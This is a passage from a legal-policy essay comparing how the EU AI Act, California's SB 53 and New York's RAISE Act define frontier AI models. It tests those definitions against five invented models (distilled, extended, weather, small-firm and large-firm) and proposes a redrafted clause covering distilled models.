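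"Eventually" is the important word. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the price used in earlier examples, a run of 10^25 costs $10 million, which is more than most start-ups can afford. If the price fell to 10 cents, the same run would cost $1 million, and many of them could afford it. Sacks therefore has a good argument against using a fixed 10^25 threshold as the only limit on the class. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems exaggerated, because most software companies build on models that others have trained.

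The usual reply is that higher thresholds and revenue floors spare small firms, and the state laws use both. If the $5 million in the example above came from the heavier duties, no company would pay more than about 1 percent of its revenue under the states' $500 million floor. The revenue floor protects start-ups more reliably than the compute threshold does, because it still works as computing gets cheaper, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

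Companies and governments can also push the other way, toward looser rules. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold, and Florida's members of Congress introduced a bill to lower the juice minimum and kept pressing the FDA. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make their arguments wrong. An agency can make those interests easier to see by publishing who proposed each figure under consideration and how many developers it would cover.

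### Federal override

Since 1990, federal law has barred states from setting identity requirements that differ from a food's federal standard. Maple syrup is exempt, and a state can ask the FDA for other exemptions.

The override applies only to foods that have a federal standard. If the FDA revokes a standard, a state could in principle write its own. States can also adopt the federal definition and enforce it themselves, which is one reason shoppers can sue under state consumer-protection laws.

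The AI proposals in Congress have taken two other approaches. The three-year ban on state laws in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have suspended the duties in those laws along with their definitions. The three proposals now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of them passed with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be covered by federal law but not by California's SB 53. SB 53 partly addresses such mismatches by requiring the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that suits the state law's purposes.

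The food rule suggests that Congress could set one national definition of a frontier model and let states decide which duties to attach to it, a compromise that none of these proposals includes. Developers would have to classify each model only once, and states could still set stricter requirements for models in the class.

However, every state would be bound by the federal definition's mistakes until the federal government corrected them. Florida could not lower the minimum for orange juice by itself, so its growers had to petition the FDA and wait four years for the change.

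## Testing a draft definition on five sample models

A legislature can find many of the errors in a class definition before enacting it by writing down some borderline products and running each one through the text. Corn Products did this to the FDA's peanut butter standard when it found a recipe that complied with only 68 percent peanuts. The procedure is short:

1. Describe each product in a line or two, with figures. Include one that plainly belongs in the class, one that plainly doesn't, and several close to each number or vague word in the draft.
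2. Decide whether the law ought to cover each product before checking whether it does. A drafter who sees the result first may start finding reasons for it.
3. Apply the text word by word, and note which words decide the result.
4. Ask someone who didn't write the draft to do the same. If the two readers disagree, the wording is unclear. If they agree on a result that nobody wanted, the rule itself is wrong.
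5. Change one clause and run every product through again.

### Five invented models

The five models below are invented. All except the weather model generate text and handle a wide range of tasks. Unless otherwise noted, their developers have finished them, offer them in both the EU and California, and have no affiliates or other large models.

Step 2 requires a statement of purpose. California's is in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The EU's systemic-risk class similarly targets risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can spread widely.

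| Invented model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Does the result fit the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large firm's model:** 2 × 10^26 FLOP; developer has $2 billion in revenue | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Yes, in both |
| **Distilled model:** another firm trains it on the first model's outputs with 8 × 10^24 FLOP; nearly the same ability | General-purpose; no presumption, but the Commission could designate it | Not a frontier model | EU: only if the Commission acts. California: no |
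| **Extended model:** open-weight model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, to which a second firm adds 2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk; second firm probably not a provider | Frontier model, but probably no frontier developer | EU: mostly. California: no |
| **Weather model:** 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP; does nothing else | Outside both classes | Not a foundation model | Yes, in both |
| **Small firm's model:** 3 × 10^26 FLOP; developer has $40 million in revenue | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Frontier model; lighter duties only | EU: yes. California: partly |

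### The large firm's model and the weather model

The large firm's model is an easy case. It exceeds both of California's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million. In the EU, its developer would struggle to rebut the presumption, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one used 20 times the threshold amount of compute.

The result is less certain if the firm never sells the model. The model stays in California's class, but its status in the EU depends mainly on whether the European Commission considers the internal use essential to a product or service for others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume an in-house model is out of scope.

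The weather model shows why a compute threshold should also specify the kind of model it covers. The model used more than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it in the systemic-risk class if compute were the only test. But the presumption in Article 51, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, applies only to "a general-purpose AI model". The Commission's guidelines say that a similar weather model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, is not a general-purpose AI model because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

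California's law would exclude the weather model from the class even with ten times the compute, because a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output". The original RAISE Act had no such requirement. It would have counted a weather model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model, because at a dollar per 10^18 operations the model would have cost $120 million, above the law's $100 million threshold.

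A harder version of this case is a weather model that other firms can adapt to predict air pollution, ocean waves and crop yields. Its developer would say these are all forecasts of the physical world, not "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The Commission's example supports that view, since it treats modelling "weather patterns or physical systems" as narrow. California's statute gives no such examples. A drafter worried about biological weapons should also add a large model trained only on DNA to the sample models.

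### The distilled model

Under California's SB 53, the distilled model falls far short of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A regulator could try to add the teacher's compute, because the total includes "the original training run" and later changes that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". That argument is weak, since the second firm trained a new model rather than changing the teacher. The firm therefore has no duties under the law, although its model is nearly as capable as one that the law covers in full.

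The EU result is less settled, partly because it is unclear how much compute to count. The total excludes the teacher's training but includes the compute used to generate non-public training data. Suppose that the 8 × 10^24 figure covers only the second firm's own training and that the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token. Generating a token then takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so a trillion tokens of answers would bring the total to the 10^25 threshold. A firm that bought those answers through an online service would not know the teacher's size, and the guidelines do not specify whether it must count operations run on someone else's chips.

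A model is in the systemic-risk class, even if it is below the threshold, when its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The second firm would point out that "nearly the same" is not a match. The Commission could still designate the model, because to do so it only has to find "equivalent" capabilities or impact.

The Commission would first have to learn that the model exists. Under the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or if it modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original compute. A model could therefore belong to the class from the moment it matches the best in the world without its developer having to notify anyone.

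The result also depends on who distills the model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. If the large firm had distilled its own model, the student would probably have been in the class from the start.

### The extended model

The extended model reveals a gap in California's SB 53. Its total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But SB 53 places its duties on frontier developers, and a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach 10^26. The original developer used 9 × 10^25 and the second firm used 2 × 10^25. On the most natural reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish or report anything about the model.

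The state's attorney general could reply that the original run counts too, and SB 53's requirement that courts interpret it "liberally" in line with its purposes supports that reply a little. The essay *More on SB 53* raises a worrying third possibility, that the law holds the original developer responsible for a modification made by someone else. It proposes a sentence to rule this out, but the enacted text contains no such sentence. Here the original developer could reply that it never trained a frontier model, unless it also had a larger model that already made it a frontier developer.

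New York copied the wording, but Cooley notes that it gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which California's agencies lack under SB 53. New York might therefore be able to clarify the point without new legislation.

The EU handles this model better. The original model passed 10^25 FLOP, so its developer already has the systemic-risk duties. The second firm added 22 percent of the original compute, which is below the Commission's one-third threshold. That is also below the 25 percent threshold in a draft of California's vetoed SB 1047, quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, but above the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested.

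The second firm avoids becoming the provider of a systemic-risk model only if it knows or can estimate the original model's training compute. Otherwise, the Commission's substitute limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies, and the firm's additional training uses six times that. The firm's legal status would therefore depend on what it knows about the original model, even though the training and the resulting model would be the same either way. A drafter could avoid this by requiring developers of open-weight models to publish their training compute.

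The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that the model's risk had changed significantly if the second firm used its 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model to break into computer networks.

### The small firm's model

The EU AI Act applies equally to the small firm's model and the large firm's, because the classification doesn't depend on revenue. The duties could be a heavy burden for the small firm, and the maximum fine is at least €15 million, more than a third of what it earns in a year. But its model used more compute than the large firm's, and users can do as much harm with it.

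Under California law, the firm is a frontier developer but not a large one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer passes both thresholds. This firm must still report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called "a high-level transparency report". The seven items that the enacted text lists for that report include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment.

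The civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to "a large frontier developer", so the small firm could hide a serious incident without facing a penalty. It would face more risk from its own staff, because the ban on retaliating against safety employees who report dangers covers every frontier developer, and a court can award attorney's fees to an employee who sues successfully.

This result only partly fits California's purpose. In SB 53's findings, the legislature promised to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier", but this small company is at the frontier. The yearly review of the law's definitions is also meant to ensure that the "large" category applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". At a dollar per 10^18 operations, training this model cost $300 million, and a firm that can raise that much is well resourced, whatever its sales. The original RAISE Act would have covered the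 firm in full because it used a $100 million spending test.

The word "control," which SB 53 does not define, could also change the result. A firm's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning any person or company that directly or indirectly controls it or is controlled by it. Suppose a technology company with billions in revenue owns 40 percent of the small firm and supplies all its chips. If that amounts to control, the small firm is a large frontier developer.

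### Redrafting one clause

The definition's failure to cover the distilled model is probably the one most worth fixing, because distillation gives other firms a cheap way to produce a very capable model outside the regulated class. One possible fix is the performance test in SB 1047's May 2024 draft, which covered models expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

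That test, as reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, bases the expectation on the "quantity of computing power" and not on how the developer used it. The second firm would argue that nobody expects a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations to match one trained with 10^26, which is 12.5 times as many. If training efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, ordinary progress would close the gap 1.4 to 3.6 years after 2024, and until then the test might miss the model it was meant to cover.

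New York's deleted distillation clause is a better starting point. The distilled model would cost $8 million to train at a dollar per 10^18 operations, which is above that clause's $5 million floor. But the spending test in the New York State Senate's original act would still have left the second firm with no duties. A version for California could keep the floor and drop the spending test:

> "Frontier model" also means a foundation model that a person trains on the outputs of a model described in paragraph (1), if the computing power for that training costs more than $5 million and the new model has similar or equivalent capabilities. A person who trains such a model is a frontier developer.

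The last sentence gives the second firm at least the lighter duties. Without it, the distilled model would become another frontier model with no frontier developer, like the extended one. The results for the other four models do not change.

The redraft introduces a new error, which a sixth and a seventh invented model illustrate. Two firms each train a general model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and the two models have the same abilities, close to those of the large firm's model. One firm took 2 percent of its training text from the large firm's model, and the other took none. The redraft covers only the first model, although the two are equally dangerous. The first firm may not know that its model is covered, because it could have collected the text from ordinary web pages. Changing "on the outputs" to "mainly on the outputs" would exempt that firm, but it would also exempt a developer that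 deliberately kept the share at 49 percent.

The redraft would also become too broad with time. Suppose that in 2030 a start-up spends $6 million distilling a 2026 model that is by then far behind the best. The new model counts as a frontier model because it is similar to its teacher, even though the start-up is the kind of company California meant to spare. The drafter could limit the clause to teachers released in the previous two years, but a developer could then wait until the teacher was old enough to fall outside it. At the same time, cheaper computing would make the clause too narrow. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, the original distilled model would cost $4 million and leave the class.

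The repair is worth making when the duties attached to coverage are light. Under California's law, the wrongly covered start-up would have to publish a short report on its website and report serious incidents, a small burden to accept for covering the distilled model. Under a licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market, so the drafter should drop the condition about where the training text came from and test what the model can do instead.
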